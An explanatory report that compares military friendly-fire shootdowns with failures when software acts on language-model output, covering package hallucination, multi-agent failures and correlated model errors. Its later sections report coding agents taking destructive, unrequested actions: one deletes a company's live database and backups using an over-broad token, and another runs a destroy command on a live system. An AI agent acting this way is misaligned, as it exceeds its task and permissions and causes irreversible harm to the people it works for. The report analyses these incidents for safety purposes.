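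The captain could still have asked the carrier by voice, which would not have depended on any of the faulty systems. He had been worried enough about the reassigned jets to call his superiors earlier that night, so he had reason to suspect that some might still be returning. But the ship had been fighting off real cruise missiles that evening, and mistaking a missile for a jet could have killed sailors. Investigators accepted that earlier decisions, some outside his control, had constrained him.

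Fixing either the equipment or the crew's preparation might have been enough to prevent the shootdown that night. With working IFF and Link 16, the tracks would probably have carried friendly labels, and even a poorly integrated crew would have been unlikely to fire. If the equipment had still been faulty but the crew had known about the faults and practised with the carrier, someone would probably have checked by radio first. Repairing the software would protect the jets until another part of the system failed, while a habit of checking would also help with faults that nobody has found yet. But a crew under attack may not have time to check every track, so it needs software that identifies most of them correctly.

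The summary is therefore accurate but incomplete, and the omission matters because other ships had the same IFF fault. It was more urgent for their crews to know that their displays might not show a friendly aircraft's reply than to know that Gettysburg's crew had trained too little. Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who oversaw the investigation, did recommend sending the report to dozens of Navy units and commands. The Navy also began 15 training initiatives alongside the software repairs, so it acted on both sets of findings.

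Inspecting each system separately would have found some of the faults behind the Gettysburg shootdown, but not all. Checking the ship's IFF against its own specification would have revealed 11 faults a day where there should have been none, so much of the trouble was a component failure. The mismatch between IFF and CEC was an interface failure, even though both systems were on the same ship. The missing warnings to the strike group and to the operators on duty were also interface failures.

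Investigators mostly blamed the captain, but they also faulted people throughout the chain of command for relying too heavily on the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). Hawley made a similar diagnosis of the 2003 Patriot crews, but those crews had received little warning that their system could be wrong, while Gettysburg's crew had been resetting theirs all evening.

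Shukla would also change the command arrangements. The strike group operated by "command by negation", under which a subordinate may act unless a superior objects. This lets a ship respond quickly to a missile, but the superior can object in time only with an accurate picture and a reliable way to reach the ship. Shukla argues that commanders should have tightened control once they knew that IFF and the data links were unreliable. Tighter control would slow the ship's response, so it would make most sense for tracks near the carrier's landing pattern, where a silent track is especially likely to be a friend. It would also require the crew to report the faults.

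### The losses of 2026

The US Air Force lost three F-15E fighters over Kuwait in March 2026, reportedly to a Kuwaiti F/A-18. The United States lost an F-16 on 4 December 2026 to what US Central Command called "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. Investigators have published no findings on either event.

New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* considers both a Kuwaiti jet and a Patriot battery as possible shooters in the Kuwaiti incident. It raises the possibility that all three F-15Es failed to answer an IFF query, or that the shooter's crew or software failed to recognise their replies. These possibilities are reasonable, but the article offers no evidence to decide between them.

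Three transponders are unlikely to have failed separately. A shared cause is more plausible, such as a wrong key loaded into all three jets, a fault in the shooter's interrogator, or a pilot who misjudged the whole formation. A pilot's misjudgment need not involve IFF or software.

Even less is known about the F-16. "Incorrect targeting" could describe a pilot who chose the wrong aircraft, a mislabeled track, or a misunderstood order. Nobody has established that an interface failure or an AI error caused any of the four losses.

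## What the military cases have in common and where they differ

Investigators have published no findings on the losses of 2026, so this comparison covers only the five earlier incidents. The table shows what one side needed from the other in each incident. Its main sources are GAO for the Black Hawks, the Ministry of Defence for the Tornado, The Washington Post and Hawley for the F/A-18C, and TWZ and Air Force Times for Gettysburg. The F-16 row has little detail, partly because the Defense Science Board gave that incident one sentence in its public summary.

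| Incident | What should have passed | What did pass | How the receiver read it | Checks on each side alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Hawks, 1994 | Flight times, a steady IFF reply, a warning from the AWACS | "As required" in the schedule, a one-second Mode 4 symbol, "hits there" | No friendly aircraft are here, so these are Iraqi | An AWACS controller checked the F-15s' Mode 4 after take-off. The board's timeline shows no such check of the helicopters. |
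| Tornado, 2003 | A Mode 4 reply, or another unit's track of the jet | Nothing | The computer counted the silence towards a missile label, and the crew trusted the label | The jet's Mode 4 passed a ground test. The battery's Mode 4 interrogator worked, but it had no Mode 1 codes. |
| F-16, 2003 | Some sign that the radar was American | A radar lock | An enemy battery may be about to fire | None published |
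| F/A-18C, 2003 | Separate judgements from two batteries, and an order to prepare launchers | A shared missile label, and the word "ready" | People took the label as confirmation, and the software treated ready launchers as permission to fire | Earlier Patriot tests had shown misidentified aircraft. No check of the jet is public. |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Mode 5 replies, Link 16 self-reports, word of which jets were still flying | Probably replies that were missing, out of date or not attached to the track | Incoming cruise missiles | The ship's log showed about 11 IFF faults a day. No check of the jets is public. |

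The last column gives limited support to the idea that the equipment was sound and failed only in combination. The public accounts record an IFF check on the day for two of the five incidents, and neither check covered what later went wrong. The AWACS query tested the F-15s' transponders, not the interrogators their pilots relied on, and the Tornado's ground test could not detect any later failure.

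### Did sound systems fail only where they met?

Evidence supports the claim. The F-15 pilots never used the Black Hawks' correct Mode 2 codes, the lead F-15's interrogator later passed its tests, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had followed its rules. Leveson and colleagues write that all the physical components in the 1994 shootdown worked as intended, "except perhaps for the IFF system".

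That is a large exception, because IFF was the equipment meant to prevent the accident, and it is not clear that all of it was working. The other cases have clearer faults within a single system, such as the Tornado's dead transponder and Gettysburg's failing IFF. The lead F-15 pilot's mistaken visual identification was also an error within one cockpit.

Some faults can be classed as either internal faults or interface failures, depending on where the analyst draws the system boundary. Gettysburg's IFF did not correlate with the network that pooled radar data. If the whole ship is one system, this was an internal fault, but if each piece of equipment is a system, it was an interface failure. Patriot's broad missile criteria are similarly hard to classify. Asking whether anyone was responsible for both sides and could have noticed the mismatch is often more useful than classifying the fault.

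The claim is about half right for the Black Hawks. The missing flight times, incompatible radios and skipped handover left the F-15 pilots without information they needed, even though every radio involved could have passed inspection. But the visual check also failed, and it was meant to work without help from other units when other information was missing or unclear.

The claim fails for the Tornado. The RAF Board found that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement, so the shootdown depended on a fault inside one aircraft. The failures between organisations explain why that fault was enough to get the jet shot down.

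The F/A-18C shootdown best fits the pattern of a failure between systems, if Hawley is right that an order to prepare the launchers set off the launch. If Central Command's summary is right that the centre ordered the launch, the misclassification is more to blame. Both batteries used the same kind of radar and software, so the misclassification could have been a fault in one product.

The Gettysburg case does not fit, because the ship's IFF was failing many times a day. There is too little evidence to say whether the F-16 case fits. The pilot had no way to query a ground radar electronically to find out whose it was, which could be called a missing interface. But the Patriot battery had reportedly misidentified his jet first, and that would be an error inside Patriot.

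A narrower claim still holds for four of the cases. An error arose in one system or in one person's judgement, and information held elsewhere that could have corrected it did not reach the shooter in time or in a usable form.

### Patterns across the cases

The most familiar pattern is treating a missing IFF reply as a sign of hostility. In 1996 the Defense Science Board said that an aircraft that does not reply is "not a friend, but not necessarily a hostile". Patriot's designers departed from this most directly, by making a missing reply one of the criteria for classifying a track as a missile. On Gettysburg, too, tracks without a friendly label were classified as missiles. The F-15 pilots gave a missing reply less weight, since their rules still required them to identify the aircraft visually. The F-16 incident does not fit the pattern, because the pilot misread a signal that did arrive.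 Nobody has published whether the F/A-18C answered an IFF query, so we can't tell whether that case fits.

In four of the cases, somebody knew something the shooter did not: the AWACS crew in 1994, the planners and other units that knew about returning jets in the Tornado case, a battery in Jordan that had seen false missiles before White's death, and the carrier's controllers in 2024. In 1994, the pilots who were shot down also lacked information. According to New World Encyclopedia's *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*, two of the officers on the AWACS did not tell the helicopter pilots that their Mode 1 code was wrong.

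Gettysburg may be an even stronger example than the official findings suggest. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, wrote about the shootdown for Station HYPO months before the Navy released its investigation. By his account, one operator on the ship had received a valid Mode 5 reply from the jet. Another had recognised the jet by its radar emissions and pressed a button to report this, but the message got stuck in the ship's software. Eyer also wrote that someone on the carrier said over the air defence radio circuit that the jet was friendly, though not forcefully enough.

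Eyer relied on unnamed sources, and the published extracts from the investigation do not confirm these details. He also writes that the ship's radar-sharing network was down, which is hard to reconcile with operators' complaints that IFF was not correlating with it. If he is right about the operators, the captain did not learn of a problem that others on the ship knew about.

In the same four cases, checks relied on a shared source. The Tornado's missing reply affected both its labeling as a missile and the result of the Patriot crew's own query. In the F/A-18C case, two Patriot batteries seemed to confirm each other. In 1994, the wingman looked at the helicopters after his leader had called them Hinds. With the invented Patriot rates used earlier, this kind of dependence raised the expected number of errors tenfold.

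On Gettysburg, the software that had kept friendly labels off the screen may also have disabled the last safeguard. Eyer explains that the ship automatically sends a Mode 5 query before every shot and will not fire at a target that answers correctly, but he also says that the ship's software was delaying Mode 5 messages. As far as is known, the F-16 pilot had only one warning, so there was no second check that could have misled him.

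Known faults that nobody fixed are harder to trace because they often go back years. After the Black Hawk shootdown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff directed the services to make full use of the Mark XII IFF system, which includes Mode 4, and to monitor its performance. In 1996 the Defense Science Board still heard conflicting accounts of how well the system worked. It asked for a thorough evaluation on the bench and in the field, and in 2005 it was still asking for a fix.

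The 1996 report partly explains this. Interest in identification rose after each accident and then faded. Leadership posts in the joint organisation rotated among the services, and the organisation retained limited knowledge of past work. The board recommended putting one general or admiral in charge. This was sensible, but the officer would still have needed money from the services that owned the equipment.

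Gettysburg's crew kept resetting an IFF system with an underlying fault that only others could repair. Eyer adds that the Navy's engineering command delivered the ship's software with faults it had not disclosed to the crew. According to Air Force Times, investigators found that aircrew were upset after the shootdown because nobody seemed to be acting to prevent another one, and gave this as a reason why the pilot's account had leaked onto social media.

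Friendly radars had also been locking onto aircraft before both the Black Hawk and the F-16 incidents. One important part of the Tornado case does not fit this pattern. The public summary suggests that the British learned only during the inquiry that some power failures might not trigger a warning, so no one had neglected a known fault.

### A hazard analysis of the unanswered IFF question

An analyst can examine an IFF exchange before an accident by asking what would happen if the reply failed in different ways. The worksheet below covers four such failures.

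| Failure | Possible cause | Effect | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reply | The transponder has no power or the wrong key, or a mountain blocks the signal | A friendly aircraft looks the same as an enemy | Label the track "unknown" and require evidence of hostility that does not depend on IFF |
| Wrong reply | The crew has set the wrong code, replies overlap, or software attaches a reply to the neighbouring track | A friend fails the check, or an enemy gets a friendly label | Display "unexpected code" separately from "no reply", and ask another unit to query the aircraft |
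| Late reply | Too many queries overload the transponder, or a relay adds delay | The crew fires before the answer arrives | Set a waiting time from measured delays, query again just before launch, and keep a way to abort the missile |
| Reply not displayed | Software loses the reply, shows an old one, or cannot match it to the track | The crew thinks that a friend who answered is silent | Query known friends regularly, show the age of each reply, and report repeated resets |

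An analyst using the first row would probably have found the danger to the Tornado, because tracing how Patriot's software handled a missing reply would have shown that the software counted it as evidence of a missile.

The second row would have shown the Black Hawks' code mismatch, but correcting the mismatch might not have saved the helicopters. Garbled replies may have been to blame instead. The Defense Science Board noted that the Mark XII signal's simple design made it more vulnerable to interference and to reflections arriving by several paths.

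Regular tests on known friends would have been useful on Gettysburg. If the display was losing half of all replies at random, five known friends would all appear correctly only 1 time in 32, so querying five would reveal the fault about 97% of the time. Gettysburg's faults came and went, however, so a morning test would have been almost no help in judging whether the display was working that night. Stale information was a recognised hazard long before 2024, since the board's 1996 list of planned AWACS improvements included fixing stale tracks.

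The same board proposed a different safeguard, which it called "Don't shoot me". Before firing, a unit would broadcast the target's position over the data link, and any friendly aircraft there would answer within a few seconds. This safeguard has the advantage of not depending on an IFF transponder, but it might well have failed in all three cases. The battery that shot down the Tornado had no data link, Gettysburg's was unreliable, and the board's list of aircraft due to receive the equipment included no helicopters. An analyst could have discovered these weaknesses by asking the same four questions about the safeguard.

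Adding more rows of this kind would also leave gaps in the worksheet. An analyst using it would not have predicted the misidentified helicopters or the F-15 pilots' haste. An analyst who starts from a list of known exchanges would probably miss a ghost track produced by two radars that nobody meant to connect. The list would also omit the F-16 pilot's problem, because there was no question he could send. The method only identifies hazards, and somebody still has to fix them.

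### Leveson's objection and the case for joint tests

Leveson and colleagues argue that accidents in complex systems often involve harmful interactions and poor communication, not just failed components. Analysts who ask only how each part can break will therefore miss some of the danger. For example, a worksheet of failed replies would not include the AWACS crews' habit of not handing over helicopters. Analysts using Leveson's method might find it, because they ask who must know where every friendly aircraft is and how that person would learn that an aircraft's position had changed.

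The US military's system safety standard covers interfaces as well as single components, but its analysis of systems that work together is optional.

The Defense Science Board proposed a more practical alternative in 1996, before Leveson and colleagues wrote their paper. It said that repeated cycles of testing and fixing were essential, and that training was the quickest way to improve. In September 1995 the services had linked Patriot, Aegis, fighters and other systems in a trial at Gulfport, Mississippi. The organisers gave a detailed briefing soon after each mission, and the board found these briefings very effective at revealing problems and their causes. Joint tests have a real advantage over worksheets because they can expose interactions that no analyst has imagined.

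People can explain away test results. In the early 1990s, trials in which Patriots and fighters shared the same airspace produced "fratricide" levels above 30% in some cases. The board thought the figures were too high to take seriously in absolute terms, because the participants had not practised such a complex arrangement. That was reasonable, but crews in a real war may not have practised it either. The board also said the Gulfport trials, at two weeks and $10 million a year, were too small for their aims. Analysis costs less and can cover rare combinations, so the two approaches work best when analysts choose which situations to try in the joint tests.

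### Limits of the evidence

Five incidents are too few to show how common any pattern is, and they are not independent. All five shooters were American, and three of the incidents happened within two weeks of each other in the same war and involved the same missile system.

These incidents also became cases only because they ended badly. Judging by its log, Gettysburg had roughly 77 IFF faults in the week before the shootdown, nearly all without incident. More than 30 US warships had taken part in the wider fighting, according to TWZ, and the Navy found the IFF problem across the fleet. Other crews apparently worked with similar faults without shooting down a jet. They may have been better prepared or had fewer friendly aircraft nearby. Without records from those ships, nobody can tell how much the fault itself raised the risk.

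The crews who held their fire, such as Patriot's Alpha Battery, are therefore especially useful for comparison. But they are in the public record mainly because their near misses happened close to a fatal shootdown.

The type of investigation can also affect how openly witnesses speak. On the day of the Black Hawk shootdown, the task force commander started a safety investigation, which promises witnesses confidentiality. The Secretary of Defense then replaced it with an accident investigation. The public learned more as a result, GAO explained, but the new board's purposes included collecting evidence for lawsuits and discipline, which gave witnesses a reason to be guarded. The board heard 137 witnesses in 42 days. The Pentagon later barred GAO from interviewing the officers who had handled the disciplinary cases, which limits knowledge of accountability more than knowledge of the causes.

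Other information is missing because of secrecy. The Defense Science Board's full Patriot report is classified, and its public summary lists a briefing on the F/A-18C without describing its contents. The Navy blacked out many of the conclusions about Gettysburg. The six-page summary that the British published on the Tornado explains causes more clearly than anything the US released on the F/A-18C.

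Exercises could provide better evidence than accidents, because observers can count both the friendly aircraft that crews "shoot" and those they correctly leave alone. Few such figures are public. Even the rate of more than 30% from the early 1990s is hard to interpret, because the board did not say in its report whether it is a share of the friendly aircraft that flew or of the shots that crews took.

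## Documented failures when software acts on a language model's output

A language model is a program that generates text piece by piece, using patterns from its training data to estimate what is likely to come next. A person can read the text and decide what to do about it, or another program can act on it without anyone reading it first. A program that acts on the text this way is a consuming system, and the point where it receives the text is an interface, like the radio path between an interrogator and a transponder.

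### How text becomes an action

The text that software acts on can take several forms. A model may fill in a structured field, such as "priority: high" on a support ticket, and a program then moves the ticket up the queue. It may produce a tool call, which names a function and gives the values to run it with. It may write an operating system command, such as one that installs software or deletes a folder. Or it may write a message that becomes part of another model's input, and the second model may then produce its own tool call.

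In each case the receiving system splits the text into parts that a program can use and carries out the instruction with whatever permissions it has. An agent repeats this in a loop. The program around the model runs each tool call, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again for the next step, until the output indicates that the task is finished. The model only produces text, so the damage an agent can do depends on the tools and passwords it can access.

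Output can have the right format and still be wrong. Suppose a shop owes a customer $12.50, and the model in its support system produces this:

```
{"action": "refund", "order": "A-1047", "amount": 1250, "currency": "USD"}
```

The text is valid JSON, a common format for structured data, with every required field and a number for the amount, so it passes the format check. But the model has given the amount in cents, as many payment services expect, while this shop's program reads it in dollars and pays out $1,250. This is an interface failure, because each side follows a sensible convention. A model can also simply make a mistake. If it writes 12.50 but gives the order number as A-1074, the output still passes the format check, and the money goes to a different customer.

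Badly formatted output is easier to notice because the program usually stops. In *MASLab* (2025), a shared code base for comparing systems built from several models, researchers examined the failures of one such system running on Qwen-2.5-14B, an older, mid-sized model. Bad formatting caused more than half of the failures on two of the three question sets and about a fifth on the third.

Developers can prevent most format errors by restricting the model, at each step, to text that fits the required pattern, but this can hide other errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 outputs break the format and 20 of the others contain a wrong value. Forcing the 50 into the right format removes every visible failure. But if 10 of them also contain a wrong value, the program now acts on 30 wrong outputs instead of 20.

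### What validation can catch

*LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, published by the software security non-profit OWASP, covers insufficient validation, sanitisation and handling of a language model's output before it reaches other components. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre also uses the older name "insecure output handling".

Validation means checking the output against rules, and sanitisation means removing or neutralising anything the receiving program would misread. For example, a model may correctly give a customer's name as O'Brien, but if a program pastes the name unchanged into a database command, the database may treat the apostrophe as the end of the text. The command then fails or does something unintended.

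The table applies several checks to the refund, assuming that the customer's order cost $40.

| Check | A refund it would stop | A wrong refund it would allow |
|---|---|---|
| The text parses and each field has the right type | "About twelve dollars" in the amount field | $1,250 |
| The amount is no more than the price of the order | $1,250 | $30 |
| The order exists | A refund on an order number that the model invented | $12.50 on another customer's order |
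| The agent has permission to issue refunds | Any refund from an agent that should only answer questions | Any wrong refund from an agent with permission |
| The amount and order match the shop's returns record | $30, or the wrong order | A refund that copies a mistake in the record |

Only the comparison with the returns record tests whether the refund is correct, and it works because the record does not come from the model. But if a program can look up the right amount, there is little reason to use a model to supply it. Models are most useful for tasks that have no such record, and their output is hardest to validate on those tasks.

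OWASP distinguishes improper output handling from overreliance, the broader problem of depending too much on the accuracy of a model's output. The distinction is useful when a person reads the output, because the developer is responsible for checking it and the reader for deciding how much to trust it. When only a program receives the output, the developer's checks also determine how much it is trusted. OWASP also warns that improper output handling can do more damage when an application gives the model too many privileges, or when nobody adequately logs and monitors the output.

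### Package names that do not exist

Programmers build much of their software from packages, which are ready-made pieces of code in public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. An install command downloads whichever package has the specified name, and installing a package can run its code immediately. Language models sometimes generate names of packages that do not exist, an error researchers call package hallucination.

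Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often this happens. They collected coding questions posted on Stack Overflow and used a model to write more from the descriptions of popular packages. They had 16 models produce 576,000 code samples. Only 7% of the output contained install commands, so the researchers also asked each model which packages the code or the task required. They checked the package names against lists from the two registries.

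Of the 2.23 million package names the models produced, 19.7% referred to packages that did not exist. The share of invented names averaged 5.2% for the three commercial models, which were versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 21.7% for the 13 open models. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so these figures are out of date. They also do not measure how often an installer would have tried to fetch an invented package, since many of the names came from answers to follow-up questions.

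Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026 and checked the package names in their answers against the live registries that November. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate of invented names, at 3.6% of package mentions, and GPT-5.4-mini had the highest, at 5.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 fell in between. Between 2.2% and 3.4% of all responses contained at least one invented name.

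Commercial models therefore seem to have improved little on this test since 2024, when the best of them invented 3.6% of names. The comparison is rough, though, because Churilov took names from install commands and import lines in the code rather than asking the models for a list. Open models show a clearer change. DeepSeek V3.2, whose weights anyone can download, invented 4.8% of names, about the same as the commercial models.

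Small open models still do much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight of them invented an average of 24.7% of the Python package names they gave. Adding information about real packages to the models' input reduced this to 11.5%. A developer who switches to a small model to save money may therefore need checks that a larger model rarely triggered.

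Checkers can also flag correct output as wrong. Python code often imports a package under a different name from the one in the registry. For example, a program imports "yaml", but the package is called PyYAML. Churilov originally counted some of these import names as inventions, and 26 of them ended up on his list of names that all five models invented. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses* reports that the measured error rate rises from 24.7% to 32.3% if researchers forget that some modules come with Python and need no package.

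An invented package name is usually harmless on its own, because the installer reports that no such package exists. The more serious danger is that an attacker will register the name and publish malware under it, as happened with at least one name in Churilov's study.

Checking that a package name exists in the registry does not show that the package does what the code needs. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 names that did not exist when the models produced them. A program that checked the registry would have rejected those 25 names in April and accepted them in November, even though the model's output was the same.

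Asking the same model again does not reliably expose the error either. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced invented names and ran each one 10 more times. The same invented name came back every time for 43% of the prompts and never came back for 39%. A developer who looks for inconsistent answers would catch many of the names that never came back, but would miss all the names that the model repeated every time.

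### Groups of models that fail together

In a multi-agent system, several agents divide up a task. One may plan a program, another write it and a third test it, with each agent's output becoming input for the next. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reported failure rates for six such systems, which ran on GPT-4o and Claude 3 models and failed on between 41% and 87% of their tasks. Only two of the systems were tested on the same set of tasks, so the rates do not show which system was best.

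Six experts read records of more than 150 runs, averaging over 15,000 lines each, and sorted the failures into 14 types. Three of them tested the categories by labelling the same runs separately. Their agreement was low at first, at 0.24 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. They rewrote the definitions until the score reached 0.88. OpenAI's o1 model then applied the labels, and its agreement with the experts was 0.77.

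The latest version of the study covers 1,642 runs. Agents that withheld information accounted for only 0.85% of the failures. In one case, an agent that handled phone contacts did not report what kind of username the service required, and the supervising agent did not request this information. After several failed logins, the supervising agent marked the task as failed.

Verification failures were much more common. Missing or incomplete checks made up 8.2% of the failures and incorrect checks another 9.1%. When one system wrote a chess program, for instance, the checking agent passed it after confirming that the code compiled, without testing it against the rules of chess.

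Withheld information mattered far more in the military cases, but the low figure here does not prove that language models share information well. Agents in the same conversation can often see the same messages, which leaves less to withhold. A labeller can also identify withheld information only if the record shows that an agent had it. The percentages don't measure how much harm each failure did, so a rare type could still cause serious harm.

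Cemri and colleagues doubt that better models alone will solve these problems, because even an organisation of capable people can fail if its structure is bad. This is plausible, but their data are not enough to test it, since researchers would have to run the same systems with much stronger models and see which failures remained. In one system, ChatDev, changes to the agents' roles and the system's structure improved results by up to 15.6%, but the system remained unreliable.

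*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes failures in groups of models that had to estimate probabilities. In one group, the later stages gave a confident answer without checking whether the earlier stages had supplied any real evidence. In another, the models criticised each other's answers, and a correct minority view disappeared. These are single cases, so they show that the failures occur but not how often.

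*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) covers more runs but includes only those that ended in a wrong answer, so it cannot show how often the same lapses occur in successful runs. If agents ignore each other just as often when they succeed, that lapse may not be what causes the failures. Testing agents one at a time would not settle this because some failures arise only when the parts interact, as with military equipment. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) makes this point about AI systems.

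### Models that make the same mistakes

A common safeguard is to have a second model check the first, which works best if the two make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models make different mistakes, using the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and of 349 models to 12,032.

The researchers took the questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong answer. In the set of 71 models, each question had three wrong answers, so random choices among them would have matched a third of the time. The models' wrong answers matched 60% of the time. In the set of 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, against about 13% by chance.

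Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong, and a program acts only when their answers agree. If their errors are independent and each question has three equally likely wrong answers, the program acts on a wrong answer about once in 300 questions. Suppose instead that the second model fails on half of the questions the first gets wrong, and that they give the same wrong answer in 60% of those shared failures. The program then acts on a wrong answer in 3 of every 100 questions, or nine times as often. All of these numbers are invented except the 60%, which comes from the study.

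Buying the second model from a different company helps only a little. In the set of 71 models, coming from the same company raised the rate of matching errors by only about 2 percentage points. Accuracy had a larger effect, as a model one standard deviation more accurate than average matched other models' errors about 5 percentage points more often. The most accurate models, which a developer would most want as checkers, therefore tend to share the most errors.

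Some of the shared errors may come from the questions. Accurate models get few easy questions wrong, so their remaining errors are concentrated on questions with a very tempting wrong answer. Mistakes in the answer key would also make models appear to share errors, because two models that both answered a mislabelled question correctly would both be marked wrong. Neither explanation makes a second model a better check on hard questions, but errors in the answer key would exaggerate the problem.

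The shared errors also distorted evaluations. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, this method overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the grading model's own company, because it counted an error as correct when both models had made it. It underestimated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked some of their correct answers wrong.

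*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell from the vote which one. If the models' errors had been independent, a vote among 15 fairly accurate models would almost always have been right.

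Package names in code show the same pattern, although most invented names are not shared between models. In 2024, 81% of invented names were each produced by only one of the 16 models. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) likewise describes newer models as making one-off mistakes, with 47 invented names among the 403 Python modules they used. But Churilov found 104 names that all five of his models invented. These were less than 5% of the distinct invented names but, by his counts, about 42% of all mentions of invented names. A second model is therefore a reasonable check on unusual invented names but a poor one on popular ones.

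A second model can still be useful if it judges an answer instead of producing its own. Spracklen and colleagues asked four models whether package names were real, and three were right more than 75% of the time. But letting a model reject its own invented names and try again reduced errors only modestly, from 16.1% to 13.0% for DeepSeek and from 26.3% to 25.5% for CodeLlama.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

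In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The AI Incident Database dates the deletion to 24 April. PocketOS and the company whose system acted on the agent's output both published accounts.

PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, wrote on X that an AI agent had deleted the company's database and its backups in nine seconds, with a single request to its cloud provider, Railway (lifeof_jer, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

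*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Railway employee Abdelwahab, gives the company's account. The agent found an access token, which works like a password for programs, on the user's computer. It used the token to send Railway a "volumeDelete" command with the identifier of the storage volume that held the database. The token was valid and the command was correctly formed, so Railway's software deleted the volume, as it would have for a human engineer's script.

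The agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem and nobody had asked it to delete a database, so the first error was in the model's output. But PocketOS and Railway also treated the token differently. In a passage that The Daily WTF quotes, Crane says PocketOS had created it only to add and remove web domains and did not know it could delete storage. Railway's software gave it access to everything in the account. Abdelwahab writes that Railway also offered narrower tokens, but he accepts that its setup process did not make the choice obvious.

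Railway's own controls also differed between its website and its programming interface. A person who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to undo it, while the same deletion through the programming interface was immediate and permanent. That difference may have seemed reasonable when the commands came from scripts that engineers had written and tested, but an agent generates the command on the spot, perhaps for a situation that nobody has tested.

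Crane later asked the agent why it had done this, and TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reprinted its answer. According to that answer, the agent had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, a separate copy of the system for testing, and had not checked. The explanation is plausible but weak evidence, because a model can generate a convincing account of its earlier output whether or not the account is true. Crane and Railway agree on the command and the token's permissions, which are much firmer evidence.

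Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, but Railway also kept copies elsewhere for disasters. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the programming interface.

Other agents have deleted data. *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes a case from that February. In October, an agent reportedly erased a whole season of a Swedish television show (TechRadar, *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere*). These reports cannot be used to estimate a failure rate, because nobody publishes how many agents run similar commands without trouble.

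In the February case, unlike the PocketOS one, a person was watching. The engineer, Alexey Grigorev, describes it in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (2026). He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources. Terraform keeps a "state file" that lists the resources it manages. Grigorev had changed computers and left the file behind, so Terraform acted as if no resources existed and began to create them all again.

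Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the process. He told the agent to delete only the duplicates, then copied the old state file across for comparison. He did not notice when the agent replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live system of his online course platform. The agent then proposed Terraform's "destroy" command as a cleaner way to remove the duplicates. The command deleted the live system, including a database with two and a half years of students' work.

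The agent had announced the command before running it, and Grigorev let it continue because the reasoning looked logical to him. That reasoning would have been right if the newer file had been in place. He had caught the first mistake because the output looked wrong, but the second command did not show which file Terraform would use. Amazon, his cloud provider, restored the database a day later from a copy that he could not see. He now reviews every Terraform plan himself and runs the commands by hand.

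## Which lessons apply to language models, and how far

Grigorev can run his own Terraform commands by hand, but nobody can read every decision of a program that makes thousands a day, so such a program needs safeguards that work without human review. The shootdowns suggest five such safeguards, but they only show the harm that followed when one was missing, not how well it would work on a language model.

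### Define what a missing answer means

Patriot's software counted the Tornado's missing IFF reply as evidence of a missile. A system that receives an empty search result repeats this mistake if it concludes that the customer doesn't exist when the database was down. A language model can also fail to answer. If a website publishes every comment unless a model labels it a threat, a comment will go up unchecked when the model times out.

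The remedy is to record "found nothing" and "could not look" as different values, and to decide in advance what the program does with each. Hazard analysis can find places where a system fails to do this. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes a version, HAZOP, which prompts analysts with words such as "omission", meaning that something fails to arrive. McDermid and colleagues think the method needs more research before it suits general-purpose AI. Omission is probably the easiest prompt to use now, because software can detect an empty field without understanding any text.

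A dead transponder sends no reply, but a language model often fills a gap with something plausible, such as an invented package name. A summary of a patient's notes that leaves out an allergy looks as complete as one that includes it. Defining what a missing answer means therefore helps with failed lookups and timeouts, but not with omissions hidden in fluent text.

### Pass uncertainty along with the label

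Army tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but the crew that fired on the Tornado saw only a missile symbol. A language model's label should come with a measure of how often such labels are wrong, or the model should at least have the option of answering "unsure".

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for software to use that option. In its example, a user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease. A calendar agent moves a conflicting work meeting, then emails colleagues the reason. Under the proposal, data would carry tags, including one for personal information that can be "yes", "no" or "unsure". Software outside the agent would check the tags before each email, block private data and ask the user about uncertain cases.

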